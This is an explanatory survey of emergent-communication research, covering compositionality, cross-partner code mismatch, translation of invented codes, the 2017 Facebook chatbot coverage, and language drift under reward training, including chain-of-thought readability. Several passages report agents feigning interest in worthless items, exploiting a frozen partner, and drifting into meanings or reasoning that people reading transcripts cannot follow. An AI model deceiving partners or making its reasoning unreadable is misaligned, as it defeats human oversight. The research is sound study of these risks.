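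Lowe and colleagues tested whether receivers respond to messages by giving the receiver every possible message in turn, keeping everything else fixed, and measuring how much its choice of action changed. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. It was close to the minimum possible in 89 per cent of the games with two actions per agent and in 99.9 per cent of those with eight. A separate model could predict the partner's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message, so the receivers lost little by ignoring the messages.

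Some measures have the opposite problem and miss listening that does take place. Instantaneous coordination, for example, tests whether the sender's messages correlate with the receiver's actions across many games. Suppose agent 1 announces its move truthfully and agent 2 always picks the best reply. The best reply depends on that round's payoffs, so after any given message agent 2 goes left about half the time and right the other half. The measure is then zero, although agent 2 relies on every message. Similarly, a negotiator's reply to "I want the hat" depends on how much the negotiator values the hat.

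Scores can also be hard to interpret. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that success is good evidence of communication in games where one agent has to identify something only the other can see, but not where messages play a supporting role. Dividing a pool of items is the second kind of game, since prosocial agents did well without messages. Lowe and colleagues advise against simply blocking the messages of trained agents, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if it never got any information from the messages. They recommend training separate agents with and without the channel, as Cao and colleagues did. The prosocial agents did better with symbols, which is evidence that they listened, but the failed reproductions weaken that evidence. Cao and colleagues also did not test what agent A would do if it received a different string.

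In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) did run such a test, in a cooperative game. A "speaker" network sees examples of a hidden rule for transforming a coloured grid, such as rotating it or swapping two colours, and sends eight symbols. An "executor" network sees only the symbols and a new grid, which it must transform by the same rule. When the executor received a message written for another example, the share of grid cells it got right fell from 81 to 36 per cent.

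Capone's speaker did not always develop a useful code, even though both networks had the same goal. When training mixed simple and complex rules from the start, the speaker ended up sending nearly the same message whatever it saw, and the executor learned to ignore the messages, a result known as a babbling equilibrium. Cao and colleagues' self-interested agents also repeated one symbol. Such repetition can result from a failure of learning as well as from a conflict of interest. Conflict is the more likely cause in their case, because prosocial agents trained by the same method did develop a code.

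### Codes that extend to new combinations

A negotiator often meets new combinations of familiar items, such as three hats when it has seen only one or two. People can handle these because language is compositional: the meaning of "three hats" depends on the meanings of "three" and "hats". A code that gives every situation its own unrelated string would not help a negotiator describe a combination it has not seen.

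Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied when agents develop compositional codes. In their game, an answerer sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style. A questioner has to work out the object's values for two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, and only the questioner knows which two. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends a symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then guesses, and both agents receive the same reward. Each attribute has four possible values, which makes 64 objects, and the researchers kept a fifth of them out of training.

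All the agents reached perfect scores on the objects they had trained on, but their codes worked very differently.

| Setting | Symbols for questions and answers | Both attributes right on new objects | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vocabulary | 64 and 64 | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| One symbol per attribute and per value | 3 and 12 | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| Small vocabulary, answerer without memory | 3 and 4 | 74.4% | 94.9% |

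With a large vocabulary, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For example, both 14-31 and 40-1 meant a filled red triangle. This code had no pairs for new objects.

In the second setting, the researchers provided as many symbols as there were attributes and values. The agents still did not use one symbol for "blue" and another for "square". The questioner's first symbol stood for a pair of attributes (X for style and shape, for example), and its second symbol served no consistent purpose. Neither of the answerer's two replies meant anything alone, but together they identified a combination of values.

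In the third setting, the answerer had only four symbols and no memory, so it could not tell the first question from the second. With four symbols and two replies, it could give 16 different answers, exactly the number of combinations it had to distinguish. The agents now developed a code that a person can read. Y asked for the shape, X for the colour and Z for the style. In reply to X, 1 meant blue and 4 meant red, and in reply to Y, 1 meant a triangle and 2 a square.

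The test had only 78 questions (six possible tasks for each of 13 held-out objects), so the three scores correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers. Still, the codes differ in kind, and the reward cannot explain why, because it was the same in every setting. The settings differed in how much room they left the agents to use a non-compositional code.

Cao and colleagues' agents had 1,331 six-symbol strings available for each possible set of values, so Agent B could have informed its partner perfectly without using a particular symbol for "ten" or "strawberry". The probe can't show whether Agent B used such symbols, because the probe takes the whole string as input.

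### Measuring compositionality

When codes are too large to inspect by eye, researchers need a numerical measure. The most common is topographic similarity, the degree to which similar meanings have similar messages. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) describe the calculation in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. For every pair of meanings, researchers count the attributes on which the meanings differ and the edits needed to turn one corresponding message into the other. The score is the correlation between the two sets of counts.

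Two invented codes for books and hats show what this captures:

| Meaning | Regular code | Irregular code |
|---|---|---|
| One book | 5-1 | 5-1 |
| Two books | 5-2 | 6-2 |
| One hat | 6-1 | 5-2 |
| Two hats | 6-2 | 6-1 |

Both codes are unambiguous. In the regular code, the first symbol gives the item and the second the quantity, and topographic similarity is 1. In the irregular code, the first symbol gives the quantity, but the second means nothing by itself, because 1 appears with both one book and two hats. Its topographic similarity is −0.5. A listener who had learned the first three rows of the regular code could work out that 6-2 means two hats. A listener who had learned the first three rows of the irregular code would probably misread 6-1 as "two books", because 6 had appeared with "two" and 1 with "book".

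Chaabouni and colleagues added a stricter measure, positional disentanglement. For each position in the message, it takes the information the symbol gives about its best-matching attribute, subtracts the information it gives about the next best, and divides by the variety of symbols in that position. The average over positions is 1 for the regular code and 0.5 for the irregular one, where only the first position encodes a single attribute. A second new measure does the same but ignores order, so it can recognise codes in which reordering the symbols keeps the meaning, as with "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats".

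These measures can underestimate how compositional a language is. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) points out that a compositional language may, like English, allow several word orders and have synonyms and words with more than one meaning, all of which lower topographic similarity. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, argues that the codes neural networks invent are often compositional in this looser way, and vary enough that standard measures miss the structure. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) extracts the smallest meaningful units from agents' messages. These units tended to carry a single piece of meaning, which suggests some compositionality, but the size of their meanings had no obvious relation to topographic similarity.

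### Whether compositionality predicts generalisation

Kottur and colleagues' results suggest that a compositional code lets agents talk about new things. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. A sender saw an object with two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 values, and a receiver had to reconstruct the object from the sender's message. The researchers varied the vocabulary size and message length, and tested the agents on combinations of values they had never seen.

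Compositionality correlated significantly with success on new combinations in only 4 of 141 settings. The researchers tested three measures in each setting, with a 1 per cent risk of a false positive each time, so chance alone could produce about four such results. In one setting they examined closely, codes that succeeded on more than 98 per cent of new combinations had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

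The variety of the training data did matter. The more possible objects there were, the better the agents did on new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions from small worlds, such as the one in Kottur and colleagues' experiment. It had only 64 objects, which agents can easily memorise, so they have little reason to find anything more general.

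Agents whose codes have high positional disentanglement usually seem to generalise, but agents can also generalise without such a code. Of the codes scoring above 0.5 on this measure, 90 per cent did well on new combinations. The corresponding figure for topographic similarity, the most common measure, was only 11 per cent, so a high score was weak evidence of generalisation. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, add that the link between compositionality and generalisation depends on the task, and that a non-compositional code sometimes generalises better.

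Conklin's account makes the missing correlation less surprising. How much a code varies predicts generalisation early in training, when some codes are still too irregular to extend to new cases. Later, the codes become regular enough to do so, and the remaining differences between them no longer affect generalisation.

Capone's experiments point to another predictor. The speaker and executor had to handle three-step transformations that were not in their training. With a code learned from reward alone, they succeeded on 15.8 per cent of them. They succeeded on only 19.2 per cent when the speaker could send unrestricted numbers instead of symbols, so the task itself was hard. The code scored low on topographic similarity and near zero on positional disentanglement. The message for two operations in a row contained the usual message for one of them in only 4 per cent of cases, compared with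 about 1 per cent by chance.

Across 50 training runs, success on new transformations had a correlation of 0.92 with how often a message identified the rule behind the transformation. More varied messages did not help by themselves. One change to the reward doubled the number of distinct messages for the basic operations, but the messages carried little more information about the rule, and the agents solved only 1.9 per cent of the new transformations. Capone cautions that the correlation does not prove that a failing code lacks only information.

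Compositional codes do have a clear advantage when a new partner has to learn them. Chaabouni and colleagues froze senders that generalised well and trained new receivers to understand them. The more compositional the code, the faster the new receivers learned it, with correlations of up to 0.87, and the better they handled new combinations. The effects were weaker but still present in receivers with a different kind of network. For a negotiating agent, the structure of the code may therefore matter more for new partners than for new item pools.

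### Whether other agents use the same code

Cao and colleagues' community experiments gave some evidence on how far a code spreads. A useful code developed in only one version, where agent A and five of its ten partners were prosocial and nobody had name-tags. Joint reward with the prosocial partners was 0.98, above the no-communication score. Cao and colleagues suspect that agent A ignored the symbols in the versions with name-tags because the tags already showed who was prosocial.

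For each prosocial partner, the researchers ranked pairs of adjacent symbols by how often they occurred, then compared the rankings between partners. If all five partners used the same code, the correlations would be close to 1. The ten pairwise correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.27 and averaged about 0.01.

So the five partners seem to have used five different codes with the same listener. Agent A could not tell who was speaking, so it would have misread any string that two partners used for different values. The codes could coexist only if they rarely overlapped, which was possible with more than 1.7 million strings available. The comparison is indirect because it measures how often symbols occur, not what they mean. Partners using different synonyms from one large code would produce the same result.

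*From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) includes another test that human languages pass easily, interchangeability, which is a speaker's ability to understand the signals it produces. In Cao and colleagues' pairs, one agent spoke and the other listened, so agent B did not need to understand its own strings. Two agents trained as speakers might be unable to talk to each other.

Codes from separate training runs are even less likely to match. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained 25 simulated pairs, each made up of a drone and a ground vehicle. The drone sees which of four areas holds a goal and guides the vehicle there by sending one of four symbols at a time. Pairs that had trained together succeeded 98 per cent of the time, but drones matched with vehicles from the other runs succeeded 14 per cent of the time.

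Some of this loss could arise because different runs use different symbols for the same meaning, as in the Lewis game with one book and one hat, where swapping 3 and 7 would repair any mismatch. Chauhan and Bera looked for the relabelling that best aligned each pair of runs, but at least 77 per cent of the loss remained. One likely reason is that the symbols did more than name the four areas. They carried about as much information about which way the vehicle should steer as about where the goal was, and different runs could mix the two differently.

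A decoder shows the same pattern. Trained on one run, it named the right area from the symbol 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.5 per cent for always guessing the most common area. On other runs, it was right 27.1 per cent of the time, and 41.6 per cent after relabelling, which is still worse than always guessing the most common area.

### From the game to English

On this evidence, the prosocial negotiators' symbols were grounded in the game, since agent B's strings varied with its values and agent A's proposals apparently varied with the strings. The self-interested agents' symbols were not grounded in anything. Neither result concerns human language. The probe turned strings into numbers that a person can read, but it learned to do so from games labelled with the true values, which a person negotiating with agent B would not have.

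Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate agents' invented messages into English. Their agents played a game in which one describes a photograph in six symbols and the other picks it out from ten. The researchers then trained a translation model on the agents' messages and a separate collection of English captions, without matching captions to messages.

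The translations often captured the main subject of the photograph. They scored between 6 and 9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human captions from 0 to 100, while translations of untrained agents' messages scored almost zero. The same method scored 5.7 on Chinese captions, although it had fewer of those to learn from. On a second measure, of how well a text fits the image, translations of untrained agents' messages scored 0.15 and human captions scored 0.29. The best translations of trained agents' messages scored 0.19, less than a third of the way from the first score to the second.

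Because the translation model had learned English beforehand, it produced fluent sentences even when the message contained nothing to translate. One translation ended with "and a mouse", although there was no mouse in the photograph. A translator negotiating on an agent's behalf could invent a concession in the same way. Translation quality on the same images did not correlate between runs, which suggests that each pair of agents had made up its own language.

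Levy and colleagues also found that codes in which each symbol or position stood for a single attribute tended to be harder to translate into English. Messages that corresponded closely to whole human concepts, such as the category of the main object, were easier to translate. A structure that helps other networks learn a code therefore does not necessarily match the concepts people use.

A code can also resemble human language statistically without meaning anything to people. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) adjusted the settings of a simple signalling game to make the agents' messages useful for pretraining a language model. They trained a small model on the messages, then on a limited amount of human text, and measured how well it predicted more of that text. Their best invented languages prepared the model better than Hindi, an outlier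 among the human languages they tried, but clearly worse than Mandarin, French or Arabic. The best settings allowed vocabularies of 1,000 to 10,000 symbols, far more than Cao and colleagues' 11. The similarity is in how often symbols occur and in what patterns, which a model could learn without learning what any symbol refers to.

Kottur and colleagues' most restricted code is the closest to one a person could use. Its dictionary has 15 entries, three for questions and twelve for answers, and anyone who memorised them could take either side of the game. But another pair of agents trained from scratch might use X to ask for the shape, and the person would have to learn a new dictionary.

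## Experiments that combine human language data with self-play

Agents that invent their own code produce symbols people cannot read, while agents that only imitate a few thousand human dialogues learn English but give in too easily. Researchers have therefore combined the two methods, using human data to teach agents the language and self-play to let them practice negotiating. The main obstacle is that the agents' language drifts away from human usage during self-play.

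### Why reward on outcomes does not protect wording

In the signalling game with one book and one hat, two agents that both swapped the English words would succeed as often as before. Ten words can be matched one-to-one with ten items in 3,628,800 ways, and all of them earn the same reward if both agents use the same matching. Only one is English, so rewarding outcomes alone does not encourage two agents that adapt to each other to keep using English.

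Training also changes the wording by accident, since REINFORCE can strengthen a stray repetition that came before a good score. A partner that is also learning adjusts to the repetition, so nothing corrects it. A person or a frozen partner would fail to understand, and the lower score would discourage the repetition.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured how far agents' wording can drift. One agent translated French sentences into English, and another translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. The researchers then gave the first agent a higher reward when its English made the correct German sentence more probable, while the second agent kept learning to translate the English it received.

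Measured against human translations, the BLEU score of the German rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the score of the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. The English messages also grew so long that the researchers had to cap their length. The reward did not encourage the first agent to end a sentence, so it tended to repeat the same token.

Most of the improvement did not depend on this drift. When the researchers froze the first agent and trained only the second, the German translations still scored 22.4, so letting the English change added only about 2 of the 8 points gained.

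### The 2017 story about bots inventing a language

Lewis and colleagues ran into drift in their negotiation experiments, and it became a news story. In a June 2017 blog post announcing the research, Facebook said the researchers froze one agent because the two had "developed their own language for negotiating" when both were learning.

A month later, the magazine Fast Co. Design published a fragment of the drifted dialogue. The agent Alice repeated "balls have zero to me to me to me", and the agent Bob replied "I can can I I everything else". By the end of July, several outlets were implying that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), the Sun asked whether machines were taking over and an Australian television channel described an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Drum's *BBC debunks spate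 of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) traced a wave of such headlines in British newspapers to the single blog post from June.

The researchers gave a different account. Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, had told Fast Co. Design that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that in some early experiments the team had rewarded the bots only for achieving their goal. After thousands of conversations, the bots were using words in ways people wouldn't. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped those experiments and added techniques that kept the English intact. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis said.

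Batra publicly criticised the coverage on 31 July. According to the fact-checking site BOOM, Batra called it "clickbaity and irresponsible" for confusing a change to an experiment's settings with unplugging an AI. The Independent, one of the papers with alarming headlines, also reported that the researchers had not panicked.

It is less clear whether Alice and Bob had a language. Batra suggested that an agent might say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, and Lewis said that "in some sense" the bots had a simple language. The Register judged that they were hardly speaking one. The printed fragment cannot settle this, because it would take a test showing that Alice's repetitions varied with what she wanted and that Bob acted on them.

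Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student, told The Register that such drift was "a very general phenomenon". Lowe, who was also lead author of the study of misleading communication measures discussed earlier, later led a systematic study of how to combine human data with self-play.

### Human data before self-play

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, asked in what order an agent should learn from language data and self-play. In one game, a speaker described an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and a listener had to reconstruct it. The target language was an artificial one with a word for each of the 60 values. In the other game, the speaker described a photograph and the listener picked it out from ten, with English captions as the human data. The researchers wanted listeners that could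 understand an expert speaker of the target language describing unfamiliar objects and photographs.

In both games, agents did best when they used all their human examples before any self-play. This contradicts the hope, common in research on invented codes, that agents can develop a language first and translate it into a human one later. Cao and colleagues proposed a similar plan, adding a layer of natural language on top of what their agents learned.

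Lowe and colleagues explain the result with a version of the game that has one property, ten values and ten words. In the target language, each word stands for the value with the same number, and only words 0 to 3 appear in the human data. The codes in the table below are invented to show what happens in each order.

| Stage of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
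| Self-play first | 4 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Then human data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Human data first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Then self-play | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 |

Self-play alone gives a perfect code, with a separate word for each value. Training on human data then corrects words 0 to 3 but doesn't change the other six. Words 2 and 4 now both mean value 2, two other pairs of words also share a meaning, and values 4, 7 and 9 have no word. The agents can no longer solve the task even with each other.

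When agents train on the human data first, they agree on four words before self-play begins. Those words work in the game, so self-play can keep them and assign the six remaining words to the six remaining values. The resulting language fits the human data and solves the task.

But self-play can fill the gaps with words that do not match the target language. The agents can pair six words with six values in 720 ways, all of which earn the same reward, and a random pairing would get only one of the six words right on average. Self-play makes the two agents agree with each other, but they will also agree with people only if the human data contains a pattern that extends to new cases.

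The disadvantage of starting with self-play remained even with ideal invented languages. Lowe and colleagues wrote 50 languages with exactly the same structure as the target, differing only in which words stood for which values and in the order of the properties. They trained one listener on all 50 and then gave it human examples. It needed about three times as many examples to reach 95 per cent accuracy as a listener distilled from 50 agents that had started with human data. In theory, a learner could notice what the 50 languages had in common and use a few examples to work out which variant the humans spoke, but ordinary supervised training does not do this.

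In the photograph game, agents that trained on human data first and finished with a long period of self-play did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. During alternation, each block of self-play usually lowered the listener's accuracy on the target language and the next block of human examples raised it again, but accuracy rose overall.

Lowe and colleagues interpret this as a search for a language that both agrees with the human examples and succeeds at the task. Each kind of training moves the agent towards one of these goals. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly, although the differences between alternating schedules were small.

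These results come from fully cooperative games in which the speaker sends one message. The agents had no general pretraining on large text collections. Developers now use such pretraining almost by default, so they rarely choose whether to start from human language.

The cooperative setting matters more for negotiation. The researchers assume that the target language can earn a high reward, so matching human language and earning reward are compatible. In bargaining they may conflict, because the people in the 2017 dialogues were generally honest and a dishonest agent can score more. Alternating between training on human data and training on reward could then produce a compromise between honesty and a higher score, depending on the weight given to each kind of training.

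### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues tested several ways of combining the two kinds of training and had people play with the resulting agents. In their game, a speaker saw two cartoon scenes, a target and a distractor, and wrote a message to help a listener pick the target. The scenes had human captions, but these were general descriptions not written for the game, so the speaker had to learn from reward which details would tell two scenes apart.

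The researchers compared the following speakers on pairs of similar scenes. Each speaker trained together with its own artificial listener, and people then judged 400 messages from each speaker. Guessing would be right half the time.

| How the speaker learned | Correct with its training partner | Correct with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone, no human data | 98% | 50% |
| Captions alone | 77% | 78% |
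| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward, with a penalty for changing its wording | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together, captions weighted lightly | 94% | 71% |
| Captions and reward together, weighted equally | 90% | 69% |
| Reranking by a learned score alone | 92% | 81% |
| Reranking by a learned score and caption probability | 91% | 78% |
| Reranking with a model of the listener | 83% | 86% |

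Success with the training partner poorly predicted success with people. The speaker trained without human data did best with its partner, but people could only guess at what it meant. Whenever reward training changed the captioning model itself, people understood the speaker less well than they understood the plain captioning model. Reward training had a similar effect on Lewis and colleagues' negotiating agent.

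Lazaridou and colleagues divide the damage into three types:

- **Structural drift** affects fluency and grammar. One speaker that learned from captions and then from reward produced "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the word. Alice's "to me to me to me" is the same kind of failure.
- **Semantic drift** changes what words refer to. One reranking speaker used "tree" for the ground.
- **Pragmatic drift** appears when speaker and listener share an interpretation that a person would not reach, even though the sentence is fluent and true.

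Automatic measures can detect the first two kinds of drift. A language model gives ungrammatical messages a low probability, and a captioning model does the same for messages that do not fit the scene. Pragmatic drift is harder to detect. The researchers estimated it from the gap between a speaker's success with its partner and its success with people.

They showed that it can occur in perfect English by letting a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene. When reward trained only the part that chose the caption, people scored 92 per cent and the artificial listener 88. When reward also trained the parts of both agents that process images, the artificial listener's score rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88.

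In one example the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person had to guess, but the listener agent chose correctly. The agents had apparently come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, perhaps that the hat was yellow, or even that the picture was darker. Two negotiating agents could do the same with "I'd like the hat". A person reading the transcript would notice nothing odd and would miss part of what the agents had told each other.

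### Letting reward choose the sentence without changing the model

Reranking did best with people because it kept the language model out of reward training. Lazaridou and colleagues first trained a captioning model and froze it. For each target scene it wrote 20 candidate captions, and a separate, smaller set of trainable weights scored them. Reward changed only those weights. The best version scored each caption roughly as

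score = *p*(listener picks the target | caption, both scenes) × *p*(caption | target scene)

The caption probability comes from the frozen model and favours natural descriptions of the target. The other factor is an estimate of how a listener would respond, which the speaker learns from the rewards.

Suppose the frozen model gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.3 and "Mike is standing by the bear" a probability of 0.2. If both scenes show Mike in a hat and only the target has a bear, a listener would pick the target half the time after the first caption and perhaps nine times in ten after the second. Multiplying the caption and listener probabilities gives scores of 0.15 and 0.18, so the speaker mentions the bear. The plain captioning model would have chosen the hat because it does not take the distractor as input.

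The speaker that scored 86 per cent with people was the only learned speaker to do significantly better than the plain captioning model, which scored 78 per cent. When the speaker could rerank captions written by people, a different scoring method reached 93 per cent. Better language models should therefore make better rerankers.

Lewis and colleagues' planning method works on the same principle, and the agent that used it without reward training scored highest against people. In both experiments, the best results with people came from using the goal to choose among an imitation model's sentences rather than to retrain the model.

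Selection can only choose among the messages a model samples. Twenty sampled captions may well include one that mentions the right detail, but 20 sampled negotiation messages might not include a rare but valuable trade. Lazaridou and colleagues expect poor results with general language models whose samples are only loosely tied to the situation. Selection also does not ensure honesty; for example, the planning agent feigned interest in worthless items.

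The researchers also tried the remedy Lewis and colleagues had used, a frozen listener, which had learned to respond to informative human captions and did not change while the speaker trained. The speaker that learned from captions and then from reward, with the penalty on its wording, improved from 69 to 75 per cent with people. The simplest reranker improved from 81 to 86 per cent, but the speaker that learned from lightly weighted captions and reward together fell from 71 to 68 per cent.

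A frozen partner can also have weaknesses that the speaker learns to exploit. The simplest reranker succeeded 93 per cent of the time with the frozen listener, 7 points higher than its success rate with people. In negotiation, the frozen partner's main weakness was agreeing to bad deals, a more serious problem because the agent profits from it directly.

### Images, language models and repeated teaching

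Lee and colleagues tried to prevent drift by adding two terms to the reward. One was the probability a language model gave the English message, which favours fluent English. The other measured how well the message matched a photograph of the scene the sentence describes, which favours the right meaning. In their example, the message to convey is "2 elephants and 1 lion". With neither term, an agent could send "floopy globber", and with the fluency term alone it could send "democracy is a political system". With both, it might send "a pair of elephants and a large feline".

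| Reward for the English message | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| German translation only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Plus match with the photograph | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Plus fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Plus fluency and match with the photograph | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The fluency scores in the table come from a language model trained on Wikipedia. With one trained on image captions instead, the combined constraints brought the English score back to 26.2, almost where it started. The German improved too, so keeping the English close to normal made the agents better at the task.

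A description of a photograph can be checked against the photograph. In a negotiation, the nearest equivalent is the final division of the items, which can show whether an offer meant what it seemed to mean. It cannot show whether a speaker who said "I need the hat" needed it.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, adapted an idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. They start with a "student" trained on human language and repeat a cycle:

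1. They copy the student to make a "teacher" and train the teacher with a partner to earn reward.
2. The teacher writes messages for a new set of scenarios.
3. The student trains briefly to imitate those messages, and the partner adapts to the student.
4. The improved student becomes the starting point for the next teacher.

The student imitates the teacher only briefly, for 400 steps compared with 1,000 steps of reward training in the small game. Regular patterns are easier to learn from a few examples than irregular habits, so the student tends to keep the structure of the original language and lose the teacher's quirks.

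The small game had 3,125 objects and an artificial language. The agents began with about 65 per cent accuracy in both the task and the language. Plain reward training raised both scores, but the task score ended higher, so the agents understood each other partly through misused words. The repeated teaching scored higher on both, and it also outperformed the other methods in the French-to-German game.

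In a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report that teaching agents from their own messages fits human text less well than mixing in human data does. However, training with human data mixed in tends to collapse late, so they combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

### Three theorems about drift

Language drift has become a practical concern again because developers now train large language models heavily on rewards for checkable outcomes, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. These rewards do not score the chain of thought, which is the working a model writes before it answers. Users have also built "translators" for the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models. One of these turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge".

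Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift mathematically and prove three theorems about it. Let *x* be a question, *z* the chain of thought and *y* the answer. If *P* describes what people would write and π what the model writes, then

drift(π) = average over questions *x* of Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) × ln [*P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the model's distribution matches that of human writing exactly, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something people would write approaches zero.

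The first theorem shows that training on outcome rewards allows unlimited drift. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write and then gives the right answer. Because the reward depends only on the answer, mixing more and more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, but the drift grows without limit.

The second theorem shows that supervised training puts a fixed limit on how far the model can drift from human language. Training on human-written examples penalises the model heavily for giving a low probability to anything in them. As long as the average penalty never rises above its starting value, the model can move only a limited distance from the examples, which are themselves a fixed distance from human language in general.

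The proof also extends to a mixture of the two. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1, training maximises the reward minus λ times the supervised penalty, and this total never falls. The penalty can then rise by at most 1/λ, so drift is still bounded, and a larger weight on the human data lowers the bound. This gives a theoretical reason for the mixtures that Lewis and colleagues and Lowe and colleagues used, though alternating updates only approximate such a total, as the zig-zag shows.

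The third theorem is that however much drift a designer allows, some model with more drift would earn more reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot keep chains of thought readable without giving up some performance on the hardest tasks.

### How much drift a given reward requires

The third theorem's definition of drift covers much more than strange wording, so the theorem is easy to misread. The best possible model always gives the right answer, while people sometimes give a wrong one. The model therefore gives zero probability to something people would write, which makes its drift infinite even if it writes every solution in plain English.

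A single question shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that people answer it correctly with probability *h* and the model with probability *r*. The smallest drift the model can have is

*h* × ln(*h*/*r*) + (1 − *h*) × ln[(1 − *h*)/(1 − *r*)]

A model reaches this minimum by writing both correct and wrong solutions the way people do, and changing only how often it produces each.

| Model's accuracy | Least drift if people are right 60% of the time | Least drift if people are right 0.1% of the time |
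|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.31 | 2.29 |
| 99% | 1.18 | 4.59 |
| 99.9% | 2.09 | 6.89 |

As the theorem predicts, the required drift grows without limit as the model approaches perfection. Harder questions also require more drift. But none of the drift in the table comes from unreadable text, because a person could have written each of the solutions.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their third theorem can be entirely in the answers, but argue that this still counts as language drift. Their reason is that typical human reasoning is wrong on a problem most people can't solve, so a model that keeps that reasoning but gets the right answer must be using the words in a new sense. But a model can instead write the rare correct argument that a good mathematician would give, which changes how often certain arguments appear without changing what their words mean.

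They also say that the theorems do not show how much drift a useful level of reward requires in practice, and that some tasks may require very little. The evidence on this is mixed. They cite the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, who found that a penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that their constraints improved both the English and the German. The theorem compares the best possible models under each limit, but real training stops well short of the best, so a constraint that steers it away from bad habits can raise the reward achieved.

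The first theorem has a similar gap. Its hypothetical model can write nonsense and still answer correctly, but real models appear to use their chains of thought. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a chain of thought with one written for a different question, the model's probability of giving its original answer fell in every case. Text that has to help the model can't drift freely, even when no person reads it. It can still become hard for people to understand while remaining useful to the model, and the reward would not discourage that.

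### Separately trained copies that understand each other less

Sullivan and Koller tested their ideas on three small language models and a set of school-level mathematics problems. They trained each model five times on outcome rewards and five times on written solutions. To measure readability, they cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0 to 90 per cent of the way through, and had other models guess the final answer from the fragment without seeing the question. They rated the text as more readable when the answer was easier to guess.

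A negative number in the table means that reward training produced less readable text than supervised training. The readers were either unrelated models or other runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reward training | After supervised training | Readability to unrelated models | Readability to its other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
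| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Llama and Gemma could hardly solve the problems at first, and their text became less readable under reward training. The difference remained when comparing runs with similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, and its text did not become less readable. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something new. A model that only has to draw on an ability it already has can keep its old wording.

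The contrast fits their explanation but rests on three models and one set of problems. Some of the apparent drift may also be ordinary error. In one Llama example, the text gave $100 as the cost of a dog when that was the price of grooming it. A word could have changed its meaning, or the model, which gets three out of four problems wrong, could have made a mistake. They did not test the third theorem experimentally.

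The loss of readability between runs of the same model is the result most like the problem of invented codes. All the Llama runs began from the same model and trained on the same problems, yet the reward-trained runs were worse at following each other's text than the supervised runs were. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction. Agents that start with meaningless symbols fail almost completely with partners from other runs, because their codes have no common basis. The Llama runs started with English in common and lost only part of it. The supervised runs also have an advantage in this comparison, because they all imitate the same written solutions.

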